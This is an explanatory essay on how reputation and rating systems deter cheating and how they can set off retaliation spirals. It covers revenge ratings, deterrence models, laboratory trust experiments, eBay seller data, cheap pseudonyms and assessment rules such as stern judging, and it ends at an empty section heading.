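# Reputation systems that punish cheating, and how they can set off cycles of retaliation

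## What does it mean to punish through a reputation, and what is a punishment spiral?

A reputation system is a set of rules by which a market collects, stores and shows information about how its participants behaved in earlier transactions. Star ratings on shopping sites are a familiar example. These systems help strangers trade by deterring cheating. A trader who cheats gets a bad record, and later partners who see it stay away or offer worse terms. The traders may be people, firms or AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions such as buying, selling or rating, and are today usually built on a language model. A trader who receives a bad rating can often give one back, so these systems can also lead to quarrels.

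Suppose a buyer pays 35 for a second-hand camera lens that would be worth 50 to her if it matched the advertisement. The lens arrives with a scratch across the front glass, and the seller does not answer her messages. She gives him a bad rating with the comment "scratched, not as described". The next morning he gives her a bad rating too, commenting "difficult buyer, avoid". She had paid on time and done nothing to him except leave the bad rating. Anyone who looks up either trader now finds one bad rating and has to guess who wronged whom.

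Her rating is a punishment, an act that lowers the payoff of someone who cheated. His rating is a counter-punishment because it punishes her for punishing him. A punishment spiral is a sequence in which each such act provokes another, until the losses exceed what the scratched lens justified.

### The trust problem and the prisoner's dilemma

The buyer could be cheated because she paid first. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, model her situation as a game in which each side makes one decision. Buyer and seller both start with 35. The buyer decides whether to send her 35 for an item worth 50 to her. If she does, the seller decides whether to ship it, which costs him 20, or keep the money and send nothing. An honest trade leaves each of them with 50. If he keeps the money, he has 70 and she has 0. If she doesn't buy, both stay at 35.

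Once the buyer has paid, shipping costs the seller 20 and earns him nothing more from that trade, so a seller who cares only about money keeps the payment and doesn't ship. A buyer who foresees this doesn't buy. The trust problem is that one side has to move first and the other can exploit that, so a trade that would benefit both may never happen. The buyer and seller hold 100 between them after an honest trade and 70 if the buyer doesn't buy. They also hold 70 if the seller cheats, because cheating only moves the buyer's 35 to the seller.

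In this game only the seller can cheat. In real markets buyers can cheat too, though they have less scope to do so. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, point out that a seller whose buyer fails to pay loses time and probably a fee, but still has the goods. They also collected anecdotes of buyers who complained without grounds, blackmailed sellers with the threat of a bad rating, or had a credit card company take the payment back. So there is some case for letting sellers rate buyers, though it is weaker than the case for letting buyers rate sellers.

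The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model for situations where both sides can cheat and neither can wait to see what the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates it with a swap. Bill has a blue cap but would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap but would prefer a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Each chooses whether to hand over their cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect). More generally, defecting means gaining at a partner's expense when cooperation would have left both better off.

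Four payoffs define the game. From highest to lowest, with commonly used values in parentheses, they are the temptation to cheat a cooperating partner (5), the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1), and the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a cheat (0). Each cell below gives the first trader's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second trader cooperates | Second trader defects |
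|---|---|---|
| First trader cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First trader defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A trader gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if the partner cooperates, and 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating if the partner defects. Defecting is therefore better whatever the partner does, but two traders who both defect get 1 each when they could have had 3. Some theorists add to the definition that the reward for mutual cooperation must be at least the average of 5 and 0. These numbers meet that condition, since two partners who take turns cheating each other average 2.5, less than the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

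### Direct and indirect reciprocity

Nothing within a single trade of this kind restrains a selfish trader, so the restraint has to come from later trades, either with the same partner or with other people. In direct reciprocity, a trader treats a partner according to how that partner treated her, as when a regular customer stops coming after a bad delivery. In indirect reciprocity, she goes by how the partner treated others, as when a stranger reads a bad rating and shops elsewhere. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, liken direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to the invention of money, with reputation as the currency.

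Indirect reciprocity is much older than the internet. Bolton and colleagues cite Vietnam after the market reforms of the mid-1980s, when the law gave traders little protection. People in the same line of business met every day in teahouses and bars and discussed which customers were reliable. An online reputation system spreads the same kind of information among people who will never meet.

Under direct reciprocity, a trader relies on her own past dealings and will herself use what she learns today. Under indirect reciprocity, she relies on what others have reported, and others will use her reports. She makes the effort to report but others get most of the benefit, which matters a good deal once reporting becomes risky.

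### Who pays for a punishment

A trader who wants to punish a cheat can give a bad rating, refuse to trade, or impose a costly fine. All of these lower the cheat's payoff, but the burden of punishing falls on different people depending on the method.

Writing a bad rating takes a buyer a few minutes and exposes her to whatever the rated trader can do in return. The rating hurts the cheat only later, when other buyers read it and turn away or bid less. It protects those buyers but not its author. A buyer who received a scratched lens, for example, already knows what the seller is like and will avoid him whether or not she rates him.

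A truthful bad rating is a public good because everyone can use it, including those who contributed nothing. In the public goods game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, each player does best by keeping his own contribution while the others make theirs. Similarly, each trader does best by leaving the rating to others. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels note in *Engineering cooperation* that models with purely material motives imply that few traders would leave ratings. A false bad rating does public harm, since everyone who relies on it shuns an honest trader.

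A trader can punish a cheat by refusing to deal with him, even without leaving a rating. The optional version of the prisoner's dilemma adds a third move, opting out, which gives both players a payoff somewhere between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If that payoff is 2, an honest trader who turns away a cheat gets 2 instead of 0, and the cheat gets 2 instead of 5. If she turns away someone who would have dealt honestly, both of them get 2 instead of 3. Refusal therefore directly benefits the person who refuses when the other trader's bad reputation is accurate, but hurts both sides when it is wrong. Other traders gain only if the loss of business makes the cheat behave better, or if they see the refusal and understand the reason for it.

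Someone who imposes a fine gives up something of her own to make another person lose, which is usually called costly punishment. Ohtsuki and colleagues compare it with refusing to help, using a model in which one person, the donor, can help another. In their numerical example, helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2. A donor who refuses keeps her 1, and the recipient goes without the 2. A donor who punishes also withholds help, but gives up 1/2 to take 2 away from the recipient. The fine hurts the recipient more than refusal does, but it also leaves the punisher worse off. A trader who spends more on pursuing a claim than the goods were worth is in much the same position.

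Some researchers call costly punishment "altruistic" when the punisher can expect no material return. Bolton and colleagues regard negative feedback as the natural way to punish altruistically on an internet platform. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak object to the label more generally, because most people who punish do expect some later gain. Whether the word fits a bad rating probably depends on the trader. A one-time buyer gets nothing from warning others, while a dealer who buys from the same circle every week may benefit from being known as someone who complains.

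### How one punishment leads to another

Escalation can take several forms, and they need different conditions and leave different traces in the records of a market.

The lens sale ended with a revenge rating. This form of retaliation requires two-sided ratings, in which buyer and seller rate each other, and the second to rate must be able to see what the first wrote. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton and colleagues suggest several motives for it. The seller may be angry, may want to deter future buyers who read his history from complaining, or may want something to bargain with. If a site removes ratings only when both parties agree, a buyer who has received a bad rating herself has a reason to agree to remove both.

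If a site allows one rating per person per trade, the exchange of ratings ends after two moves. The buyer still carries her bad mark into every later trade, and people who have never heard of the lens may refuse to deal with her. Other rules can allow longer exchanges. When eBay introduced ratings in 1996, any member could rate any other, whether or not the two had traded.

A trade that goes wrong can leave both sides honestly dissatisfied, so matching bad ratings do not prove retaliation. The order and timing of the ratings are better evidence. If the two traders judged independently, who rated first would make little difference. When sellers retaliate, their bad ratings come soon after the buyers', and the two ratings agree more closely when the seller rates second than when the seller rates first.

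Regular partners can fall into a feud even without ratings. Suppose two dealers swap goods every week, with the payoffs in the table. One week the first dealer sends worthless goods and gets 5, while the second gets 0. The next week the second dealer does the same to him, and the payoffs reverse. Each has now made 5 over two weeks, instead of the 6 that honest dealing would have brought. If the first dealer accepts that they are even, each has lost only one point. If he treats the retaliation as a new offence and answers it, they can go on alternating, each losing a point every two weeks. If both begin to cheat in the same week, each loses two points a week.

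This retaliation between two dealers is a failure of direct reciprocity, and an analyst who looked only at ratings could miss it. Delivery and payment records would show a run of bad trades between the two, each following a bad trade by the other, while both traded normally with everyone else. That normal trade suggests retaliation rather than a supply problem, because a dealer whose supplier had let him down would send poor goods to all his customers.

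Indirect reciprocity can also go wrong when someone misreads a refusal. Suppose a dealer looks up the man who sold the scratched lens, sees his bad rating and declines to do business with him. She has used the reputation system as intended, but an onlooker who sees only the refusal may rate her as uncooperative. A second onlooker trusts that rating, refuses to deal with her, and gets a bad rating in turn.

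An assessment rule determines which actions earn a good or a bad reputation. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, describe the problem for the simplest kind, which considers only whether a person helped or refused. Under such a rule, anyone who refuses a "bad" partner becomes "bad". They distinguish this justified defection from the unjustified kind, but note that the distinction is hard to apply. To tell the two apart, an onlooker has to know the record of the person refused, and judging that record requires knowing about the people that person had dealt with, and so on.

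In market data, misread refusals would appear as bad standing that spreads from trader to trader among people who haven't cheated anyone. This wouldn't require any pair to meet twice, because the bad opinion would come from bystanders. Where a site accepts ratings only for completed trades, a refusal doesn't affect anyone's rating. The danger arises where others can see declined offers or cancelled orders, or where traders talk to each other.

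Fear of retaliation can also stop a buyer from punishing at all. Suppose the buyer of the lens had realized that a bad rating would bring her no material gain and might provoke one that spoiled her clean record. She would have put the lens in a drawer and written nothing. There would have been no retaliation, and the seller's next customer would have seen a spotless history. A paper on eBay, *The Retaliatory Feedback Problem*, is named after this practice of withholding negative ratings for fear of retaliation. *Estimating trading risks through online feedback* (2008), from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, calls the fear plausible on eBay because each trader's report is immediately visible to the trading partner.

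Silence is the hardest of these outcomes to detect because it leaves no rating. Dellarocas and Wood (2008), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, call it reporting bias when traders are more inclined to report some outcomes than others. If fear keeps buyers silent, ratings should be missing more often after bad trades than after good ones, and the remaining ratings should look better than the trades behind them. Some buyers might also hold back a bad rating until the seller has left a good one. But fear is only one possible cause of missing ratings. A mildly disappointed buyer may keep quiet out of leniency when she cannot tell whether the seller or the postal service scratched the glass.

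## When does a visible bad record deter cheating?

A seller who thinks about cheating can compare what he would gain today with what a bad rating would cost him later. That cost depends on how likely the buyer is to rate him, how much business the rating drives away, how long it stays visible, and whether he can escape it by opening a new account.

### The deterrence condition

The small model below uses illustrative numbers, not data from an actual market. A seller makes one trade per period. Cheating brings him a one-time gain, g. If he cheats, he gets a bad mark with probability p. If he deals honestly, he still gets one with probability e, because a parcel may go missing or a buyer may misjudge him. A mark costs him L in each of the next k periods, because buyers turn away or bid less. He values each period at d times the one before it, where d is less than 1, either because he prefers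 money now or because he may leave the market.

Seen from today, a mark costs L × (d + d² + … + dᵏ). A cheat expects to bear p times that cost and an honest seller e times, so only the difference counts against cheating. Honesty pays if

g ≤ (p − e) × L × (d + d² + … + dᵏ).

Suppose g = 30, L = 10, d = 0.9 and e = 0.05. If the mark never expires, the sum in brackets is 9 and the mark costs the seller 90. With p = 0.6, cheating raises the chance of a mark by 0.55, so it costs 49.5 on average, which is more than the 30 it brings in. With p = 0.25, it costs only 18 on average, so the seller cheats.

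| Probability that a cheat gets a mark | Expected cost of cheating, permanent mark | Shortest mark that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 85.5 | 5 periods |
| 0.80 | 67.5 | 6 periods |
| 0.60 | 49.5 | 9 periods |
| 0.50 | 40.5 | 13 periods |
| 0.40 | 31.5 | 29 periods |
| 0.25 | 18.0 | none |

When buyers keep quiet, for instance because they fear a revenge rating, p falls. A site can make up for some of this by showing marks for longer, but each added period deters less because the seller gives little weight to distant periods. If p falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the mark must stay visible more than three times as long to deter cheating, and below about 0.38 even a permanent mark is not enough. The site would then need a harsher penalty. At p = 0.25, a permanent mark would deter cheating if it cost the seller about 17 per period instead of 10, but honest sellers with false marks would also lose the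 larger amount.

False marks also weaken deterrence directly, because a seller who may get a mark anyway has less reason to avoid one. If e rises from 0.05 to 0.15 while p stays at 0.6, the shortest mark that deters cheating rises from nine periods to 13. If e is above roughly 0.27, no mark is long enough to deter cheating. Even at e = 0.05, about 37% of established honest sellers have at least one mark showing at any time if marks last nine periods, and 64% of honest sellers have one after 20 trades if marks are permanent. Buyers who notice how many honest sellers have marks would probably stop taking a single mark seriously, which would lower L and weaken deterrence further.

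The argument for forgiveness is that a mark only needs to last long enough to deter cheating. At p = 0.6, an eight-period mark makes cheating cost 28.2, slightly too little to deter a seller who would gain 30, while a nine-period mark makes it cost 30.3. A longer mark isn't needed to deter that seller, and it adds to what honest sellers lose through false marks. But a site's operators don't know what each seller stands to gain. Deterring a seller who would gain 45 takes a 23-period mark, and a seller who would gain 50 would cheat however long the mark lasted.

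Whether a bad record deters cheating depends as much on the seller's plans as on the site's rules. At p = 0.6, a permanent mark deters cheating only if d is at least about 0.85. A seller who plans to close his account after this sale has no later sales to lose, so no rating can deter him.

### A laboratory market with and without feedback

The game described earlier, in which a buyer pays 35 for an item worth 50 to her, comes from an experiment that Bolton and colleagues ran with 144 Penn State students in 2002. Each unit was worth one cent. Each student played 30 rounds, half as a buyer and half as a seller, and knew from the start how many rounds there would be.

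The researchers set up three markets of 48 students each. In the strangers market, buyers never met the same seller twice and could not see a seller's history. The feedback market rotated partners in the same way, but a computer showed each buyer which earlier orders the seller had shipped. In the partners market, the same two students traded with each other throughout.

The table combines the original buying rates with completed-trade and shipping figures from Bolton and Ockenfels (2008), *The Limits of Trust in Economic Transactions*. The shipping rate for partners follows from the other two numbers in its column.

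| | Strangers | Feedback | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer sends the money | 37% | 56% | 83% |
| Paid seller ships | 39% | 73% | about 89% |
| Trade completed | 14% | 41% | 74% |

A buyer who spends 35 on an item worth 50 to her breaks even if sellers ship 70% of the time. Sellers in the strangers market shipped far less often than that, and buying declined over the rounds. Feedback raised the shipping rate to just above 70% and nearly tripled the number of completed trades.

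Buyers in the feedback market ordered 65% of the time from a seller who had shipped his last order and 33% of the time from one who hadn't. Each honest sale earned a seller 15 cents, so the drop of 32 percentage points cost him about 5 cents each time it was his turn to sell. Keeping the buyer's money had earned him an extra 20 cents. By this rough estimate, failing to ship left him worse off only after five more turns as a seller, assuming his record didn't recover in between. This fits the collapse of trading in the last two rounds of both the feedback and the partners markets. Some sellers were also slow to see the benefit of a good record. About 40% of sellers who received an order in the first round of the feedback market didn't ship it, although sellers who shipped more often earned more over the whole session.

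The partners market did better than the feedback market, although standard game theory implies that they should do equally well because buyers have the same information about sellers in both. Bolton and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a public-good problem in the feedback market, where what a buyer learns by taking a chance on an untried seller helps only later buyers. Buying from an untried seller returned an average of 40 cents in the partners market but 31 cents in the feedback market, less than the 35 cents from not buying.

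Cheating also hurt sellers who had done nothing wrong. A buyer whose last order never arrived became less willing to buy from anyone. When a seller had shipped his last order, a buyer was about 11 percentage points more likely than average to buy from him if her own last purchase had gone well, but only 2 points more likely if it had not. The cheater didn't bear the other sellers' losses, so his penalty was smaller than the damage he did.

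The penalty for a bad record can be larger when buyers can choose between sellers. Bolton and Ockenfels report a later experiment, run with Claudia Loebbecke, in which each buyer could pick one of two sellers. Competition generally raised trust and honest dealing, and buyers usually refused a seller with a bad record even when he offered a substantial discount. In the small model, a rival who is ready to take the order raises L.

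These results all come from unusually favourable conditions. The computer recorded every failure to ship and never made a mistake, so p was 1 and e was 0. Nobody could change names, and sellers could not rate buyers in return. In the eBay data that Bolton and Ockenfels cite, traders rated only about half of all transactions, and fewer than 0.5% of the ratings were negative. If cheated buyers on eBay were no more likely than others to leave a rating, p was at most about 0.5.

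### Black marks and changing temptations

The gain from cheating varies from one trade to the next. A contractor may do careful work for months and then get a chance to save a lot by cutting corners. Aperjis, Zeckhauser and Miao (2014) model this situation in *Variable temptations and black mark reputations*, where a seller's reputation is just a count of recorded betrayals, or "black marks". They compare it to the files of the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that takes complaints about firms. The bureau knew how many complaints a firm had received but not how many sales it had made.

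In each period a buyer meets a random seller, sees his count and decides whether to trust him. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she does and he is honest, both get 1. If he cheats, she loses 1 and he gets 1 + x, where x is the temptation in that trade, which only he can see. The buyer therefore gains on average from trusting the seller only if he is honest more than half the time. After each period, the seller stays in the market for another with probability s.

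Buyers in this model trust a seller until his count reaches a cutoff, and never again after that. The seller cheats whenever the temptation exceeds

s × (p − e) × (value of his present record − value of a record with one more mark).

The same deterrence condition applies, with p and e as before, except that the loss from a mark now depends on how many the seller already has. A seller with a clean record can stay in business after getting a mark, but one more would end the business of a seller who is one short of the cutoff. Aperjis and colleagues prove that sellers in this model cheat less as their count rises.

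In one of their examples, sellers stay in the market with probability 0.98, recording is perfect, and the temptation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 30. The highest workable cutoff is then ten marks. If buyers waited for an eleventh, sellers with clean records would cheat more than half the time, and nobody would want to trade with them. Solving their equations for a cutoff of ten shows that a seller with a clean record cheats in about 48% of his trades, one with five marks in a little over a third, and one with eight in 18%. A seller with nine marks never cheats.

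This result assumes that all sellers have the same character. In an earlier version, Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser (2010) point out that it is counterintuitive, because people expect a bad record to reveal a bad seller. If sellers differ in character, a high count may be a warning.

Aperjis and colleagues show that adding a seller's number of trades to his record doesn't raise the highest workable cutoff for bad marks, even if he has completed thousands of sales. His incentive to be honest depends on how many more marks he can receive before he reaches the cutoff. If buyers allowed him extra marks because of his long history, he would use them up by cheating.

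Buyers and sellers may also disagree about the cutoff. Sellers always prefer the highest cutoff that works. Buyers gain from a strict cutoff because the sellers they still trust behave better, but lose because fewer sellers remain. In one example, when temptations range up to 10, buyers do best if a single mark ends a seller's business, while sellers prefer a cutoff of four marks. When the largest temptation is between 49 and 82, both sides prefer a cutoff of three.

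In the model, exclusion can also be temporary, with buyers refusing to deal with a seller for a fixed number of periods after each mark and then trusting him again. Aperjis and colleagues derive the shortest exclusion that keeps sellers honest at least half the time. With a survival probability of 0.98 and temptations of up to 30, their formula gives four periods if recording is perfect. If 40% of betrayals go unrecorded and 5% of honest trades earn a mark, it gives nine periods. The first illustration also gave nine periods, but this is a coincidence. If 75% of betrayals go unrecorded, no length of exclusion is enough. In both models, poorer recording requires longer punishment, and if recording is poor enough, punishment no longer deters cheating.

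For this kind of forgiveness, buyers need to know when a mark was given. From a count alone, they can't tell whether a seller with one mark got it yesterday or has already been excluded for long enough. Showing only recent ratings solves this problem if the window is at least as long as the exclusion needs to be. A score that gives recent marks more weight also solves it.

Forgetting marks at random works less well than setting a higher cutoff for exclusion. In an example with perfect recording, a cutoff of three marks gives the seller an expected lifetime payoff of 71.53 and the buyer 0.28 per period. If the site instead excludes sellers after one recorded mark but randomly omits some betrayals from the record, the buyer gets at most 0.087 per period when the seller's payoff is the same. When honest sellers sometimes get false marks, random forgiveness can improve on always excluding sellers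 after one mark, but a higher cutoff did better still in the examples. Aperjis and colleagues conjecture that this holds generally but have not proved it.

### eBay sellers after a first negative rating

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed the histories of eBay sellers and found that a seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. If those rates lasted for four weeks, sales would fall by about 28% instead of rising by 22%.

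Later negative ratings affected sales much less than the first did, and they arrived 25% faster. This looks like the opposite of the black mark model, where sellers become more careful as their records get worse.

The difference may arise because a seller close to a cutoff has more to lose from another mark than he had from the first, while these eBay sellers had less. In the small model, suppose a seller loses 10 per period from a first mark and only 4 more from a second. With p = 0.6 and permanent marks, the expected loss from cheating drops from 49.5 to 19.8 once he has his first mark, so cheating for a gain of 30 becomes worthwhile. An earlier version of the eBay study, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2004), contains a similar model, in which a first negative lowers a seller's reputation and he then puts in less effort.

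But sellers also differ from each other. A careless seller is likely to get a first negative early and a second soon after, without changing his behaviour. Aperjis and colleagues mention such differences as a reason their result doesn't conflict with the eBay data.

The change could also come from buyers. A buyer who sees an earlier complaint may feel more comfortable adding her own, or may blame a late parcel on the seller's dishonesty rather than the post. More negative feedback would then appear even if the seller behaved exactly as before. This matters for punishment spirals because one undeserved mark could make the next more likely.

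Cabral and Hortaçsu found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that shortly before leaving, sellers received more negatives than their lifetime average. Some may have decided to leave and then stopped caring about their ratings, like the students in the last rounds of the laboratory market. Others may have left because of a run of bad ratings. How quickly negatives arrive can't distinguish these explanations. Test purchases from the same sellers before and after their first negative would show whether the goods got worse or only the ratings did.

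If weaker incentives are the main cause, a site should make sure that later bad marks still hurt the seller. EachNet, a Chinese auction site that Aperjis and colleagues describe, warned a seller each time it upheld a complaint against him and expelled him after the third. A long record of good ratings creates a similar problem, because each new rating barely changes a lifetime average. Bolton and colleagues note that this gives established sellers a growing incentive to exploit their reputations, and they advise against relying on a cumulative score alone.

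### Cheap pseudonyms

A seller with a bad record may be able to close his account and return under a new name. In the small model, a mark can then never cost him more than starting over. If buyers treat newcomers as well as established sellers with clean records, starting over costs nothing, and no reporting rate will deter him. To prevent a gain of 30 at p = 0.6, starting over has to cost about 55. Newcomers therefore have to be treated as if they had already cheated, for example by earning 10 less on each of their first nine trades, as a seller with a nine-period mark does.

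In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) examine whether a market can avoid this. In their model, members meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0, and someone who defects on a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. After each period, some members leave and the same number join. Everyone can see the past actions taken under each name.

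If names are fixed, a simple rule can keep everyone honest, as long as no more than half the members leave each period. Members cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and defect against anyone who broke it. The rule fails if members can change names freely, because a defector can return the next period as a newcomer, and others will cooperate with them.

In theory, a market can keep trusting newcomers if everyone cooperates until somebody defects, and then everyone defects for good. No one can escape the collapse by changing names, so no one wants to cause it. But one member who is malicious or presses the wrong key would bring down the whole market. Friedman and Resnick prove that if such mistakes have even a small, persistent probability, no equilibrium in a large market sustains much more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting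 poor treatment at first.

The dues are wasteful as well as unfair to honest newcomers. When an established member defects on a newcomer who cooperates, their combined payoff is 1, instead of the 2 they would get from an honest trade. Friedman and Resnick describe a similar loss in an online support group for parents of premature babies, after a girl who claimed to be 15 deceived its roughly 400 members for months. Many parents stopped posting, the group began checking that people really had premature children, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

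Newcomers may be risky to buy from even when sellers can't change names. In the experiment by Bolton and colleagues, buyers lost money on untried sellers although nobody could return under a new name. A lower price can compensate buyers for this risk. Bolton and Ockenfels cite work showing that trust can survive free name changes if buyers deal with newcomers only at a discount, which is a form of dues.

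An entry fee for each new name deters cheating just as well and lets buyers trust newcomers from the start, but it also keeps out people who would gain less from the market than the fee. Friedman and Resnick therefore suggest "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A certificate provider would give each person one name for a given market, and encryption would keep that name separate from the person's real identity. Members could stay anonymous but couldn't start again under a new name. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) proposes a related separation for online discussion, with credentials that let people authenticate themselves without publicly revealing who they are. Cheaters returning under new names could be a more severe problem among AI agents, whose operators may be able to create many accounts cheaply.

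When traders can't replace their names, bad ratings are harder to escape, including false ones. An honest seller who receives an undeserved bad rating on a site with free name changes can start again under a new name and earn trust as a newcomer. With a once-in-a-lifetime identifier, he has to wait for the rating to expire or persuade someone to remove it.

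## How does one mistake start a cycle between two traders or across a market?

An honest seller who receives a false mark loses some business, and the mark can also provoke further punishment. A buyer whose parcel goes missing may retaliate against a seller who sent it in good faith. Bystanders who disagree about a trader may then start to punish each other over how they treated him. Game theorists have studied both kinds of cycle, the first between two partners who meet repeatedly and the second in a population of strangers.

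### Two traders after one accident

Suppose the two dealers who swap goods every week for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 both follow tit-for-tat. Each deals honestly the first time and then copies what the other did the week before. In week 2 the first dealer means to send good stock but packs the wrong box.

| Week | First dealer | Second dealer | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | honest | honest | 3, 3 |
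| 2 | cheats by accident | honest | 5, 0 |
| 3 | honest | cheats in return | 0, 5 |
| 4 | cheats in return | honest | 5, 0 |
| 5 | honest | cheats in return | 0, 5 |

After week 2 both dealers follow their rule perfectly, and the feud goes on because they do.

Only a second mistake can end the alternation. If the dealer who was about to cheat sends good stock by accident, both deal honestly from then on. If the dealer who was about to be honest sends bad stock by accident, both cheat from then on and earn 1 each per week. When mistakes in the two directions are equally likely, the dealers move from any outcome to another as often as they move back, so in the long run all four outcomes (both honest, both cheating, only the first cheating, only the second cheating) become equally common. Each dealer's average falls from 3 to (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if each decided by coin toss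 every week.

More careful packing delays the decline but doesn't raise that average. If each dealer errs in one move out of 100, the first mistake comes after about 50 weeks, but the mistake that would end the feud takes just as long.

The assumption of symmetric errors also somewhat favours tit-for-tat. Parcels go missing by accident, but a dealer who intends to send rubbish seldom sends good stock by accident. If mistakes only ever make an honest dealer appear to cheat, the dealers never escape mutual cheating once it starts, and their average payoff eventually falls to 1.

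### Generosity and contrition

A dealer who follows a generous version of tit-for-tat responds to cheating with honest dealing with probability q. A higher q ends feuds sooner but weakens the deterrent against deliberate cheating, which limits how generous the dealer can be.

A partner who cheats once and then returns to honest dealing gains 2 in the first week (5 instead of 3). If the generous dealer retaliates, the partner loses 3 in the second week (0 instead of 3). Retaliation has probability 1 − q, so a single act of cheating doesn't pay if 2 ≤ 3 × (1 − q), which means q can be at most 1/3. A partner who cheats every week gets 5 when the dealer overlooks it and 1 when he doesn't, an average of 1 + 4q. This stays at or below 3 if q is at most 1/2. The dealer has to respect both limits, so the smaller one binds. With T for the temptation payoff, R for the reward, P for mutual punishment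 and S for the sucker's payoff, the general formula is

q ≤ min(1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)),

which is 1/3 here. The calculation assumes that mistakes are rare and that the dealers care as much about next week as about this one.

When q is 1/3, an accident sets off an exchange that lasts three weeks on average, counting the week of the accident, and the pair loses one point in each of those weeks. If each dealer errs in 1% of his moves, both average about 2.97 points a week, compared with 2.25 under plain tit-for-tat. A dealer who overlooked half of all offences would end feuds even faster, but a partner could then cheat him every other week and average 3.25.

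A contrite dealer who has cheated by accident accepts the retaliation and doesn't cheat back. In the example, the second dealer cheats in return in week 3, the first dealer accepts this, and both are honest again in week 4. Each has lost one point in total. Contrition doesn't reduce the punishment for deliberate cheating, because the partner still retaliates every time.

But a dealer can be contrite only about a mistake he knows he made. If he sent good stock and the carrier crushed it, the buyer's retaliation looks to him like an unprovoked offence. He retaliates in turn, the buyer sees that as a second offence, and the feud resumes. Generosity still works here, since it doesn't depend on what either of them believes. It may also help if the buyer tells the dealer about the crushed box before she retaliates, so that he knows why.

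### Four ways to judge a refusal

A contrite dealer tells retaliation he has earned from an unprovoked offence. In a market, bystanders must make the same distinction when they judge other people's dealings. Most models of these judgements use the donation game, in which one trader, the donor, can give another, the recipient, a benefit b at a smaller cost c to himself. The donor helps recipients he considers good and refuses those he considers bad. Observers then label the donor good or bad according to an assessment rule, and he keeps that label until his next turn as a donor.

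*Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022) compares four such rules. The table shows the label a donor earns under each.

| Assessment rule | Helps a good trader | Refuses a good trader | Helps a bad trader | Refuses a bad trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
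| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

All four prescribe the same treatment for a good trader. They differ only in how to treat a bad one, and that difference determines whether one punishment leads to another.

Under image scoring, the simplest kind of rule, a donor's new label depends only on whether he helped or refused. He helps traders labeled good and refuses those labeled bad, so his new label matches the label of whoever he met. One false bad label can therefore pass from trader to trader. If errors in both directions are equally common, the market drifts until half of all labels are bad, just as the two dealers drifted into cheating half the time.

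Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, also point out an incentive problem with image scoring, which is that the recipient's label has no effect on the donor's future. The donor should therefore help everyone, including cheats, if he gains more from a good label than he loses by helping, and no one if he gains less. Only a donor who is exactly indifferent has no reason to depart from the rule of helping the good and refusing the bad.

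Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, give exact conditions for the case where everyone shares one record. For donors to prefer helping the good and refusing the bad,

- b × (the rise in the chance of a good label from helping a good trader) must be greater than c, and
- b × (the rise in the chance of a good label from helping a bad trader) must be less than c.

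With b = 5, c = 1 and a 2% chance of a wrong label, helping a good trader raises the chance of a good label from 2% to 98% under all four rules, which is worth 4.8. Under image scoring, helping a bad trader is also worth 4.8, so the second condition fails. Helping a bad trader is worth nothing under simple standing and shunning, and −4.8 under stern judging.

Shunning meets both conditions but still works badly. A donor who meets a bad trader gets a bad label whether he helps or refuses, so he can lose his reputation through bad luck in whom he meets, and half the market again ends up with bad labels. Simple standing and stern judging both let a donor refuse a bad trader without losing his good label. In a market with one shared record, this keeps a false bad label from spreading. The trader who has it loses some help, but those who refuse him stay in good standing, and he recovers when he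 next helps someone good.

### The leading eight

Simple standing and stern judging belong to a family of rules that theorists call the leading eight. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found them by searching through rules that also consider the donor's reputation before he acted. With two possible labels for each trader and two possible actions, an observer can face eight situations, which allows 256 assessment rules. Combined with the 16 possible rules for when to help, these make 4,096 strategies. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) explain in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* that under all eight successful strategies, helping a good trader earns a good label and refusing him earns a bad one. A trader in good standing who refuses to help a bad trader also keeps his good label.

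The eight rules differ in how they label a trader in three other cases: when a good trader helps a bad one, when a bad trader helps another bad one, and when a bad trader refuses to help another bad one. In each case the label can be good or bad, which gives eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2).

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) characterises all the stable rules for a shared record, allowing for several types of error and for costly punishment as a third option alongside helping and refusing. Its conditions reproduce the leading eight, which strengthens the case for excusing justified refusals, as long as everyone agrees on who is bad.

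### How a disagreement spreads

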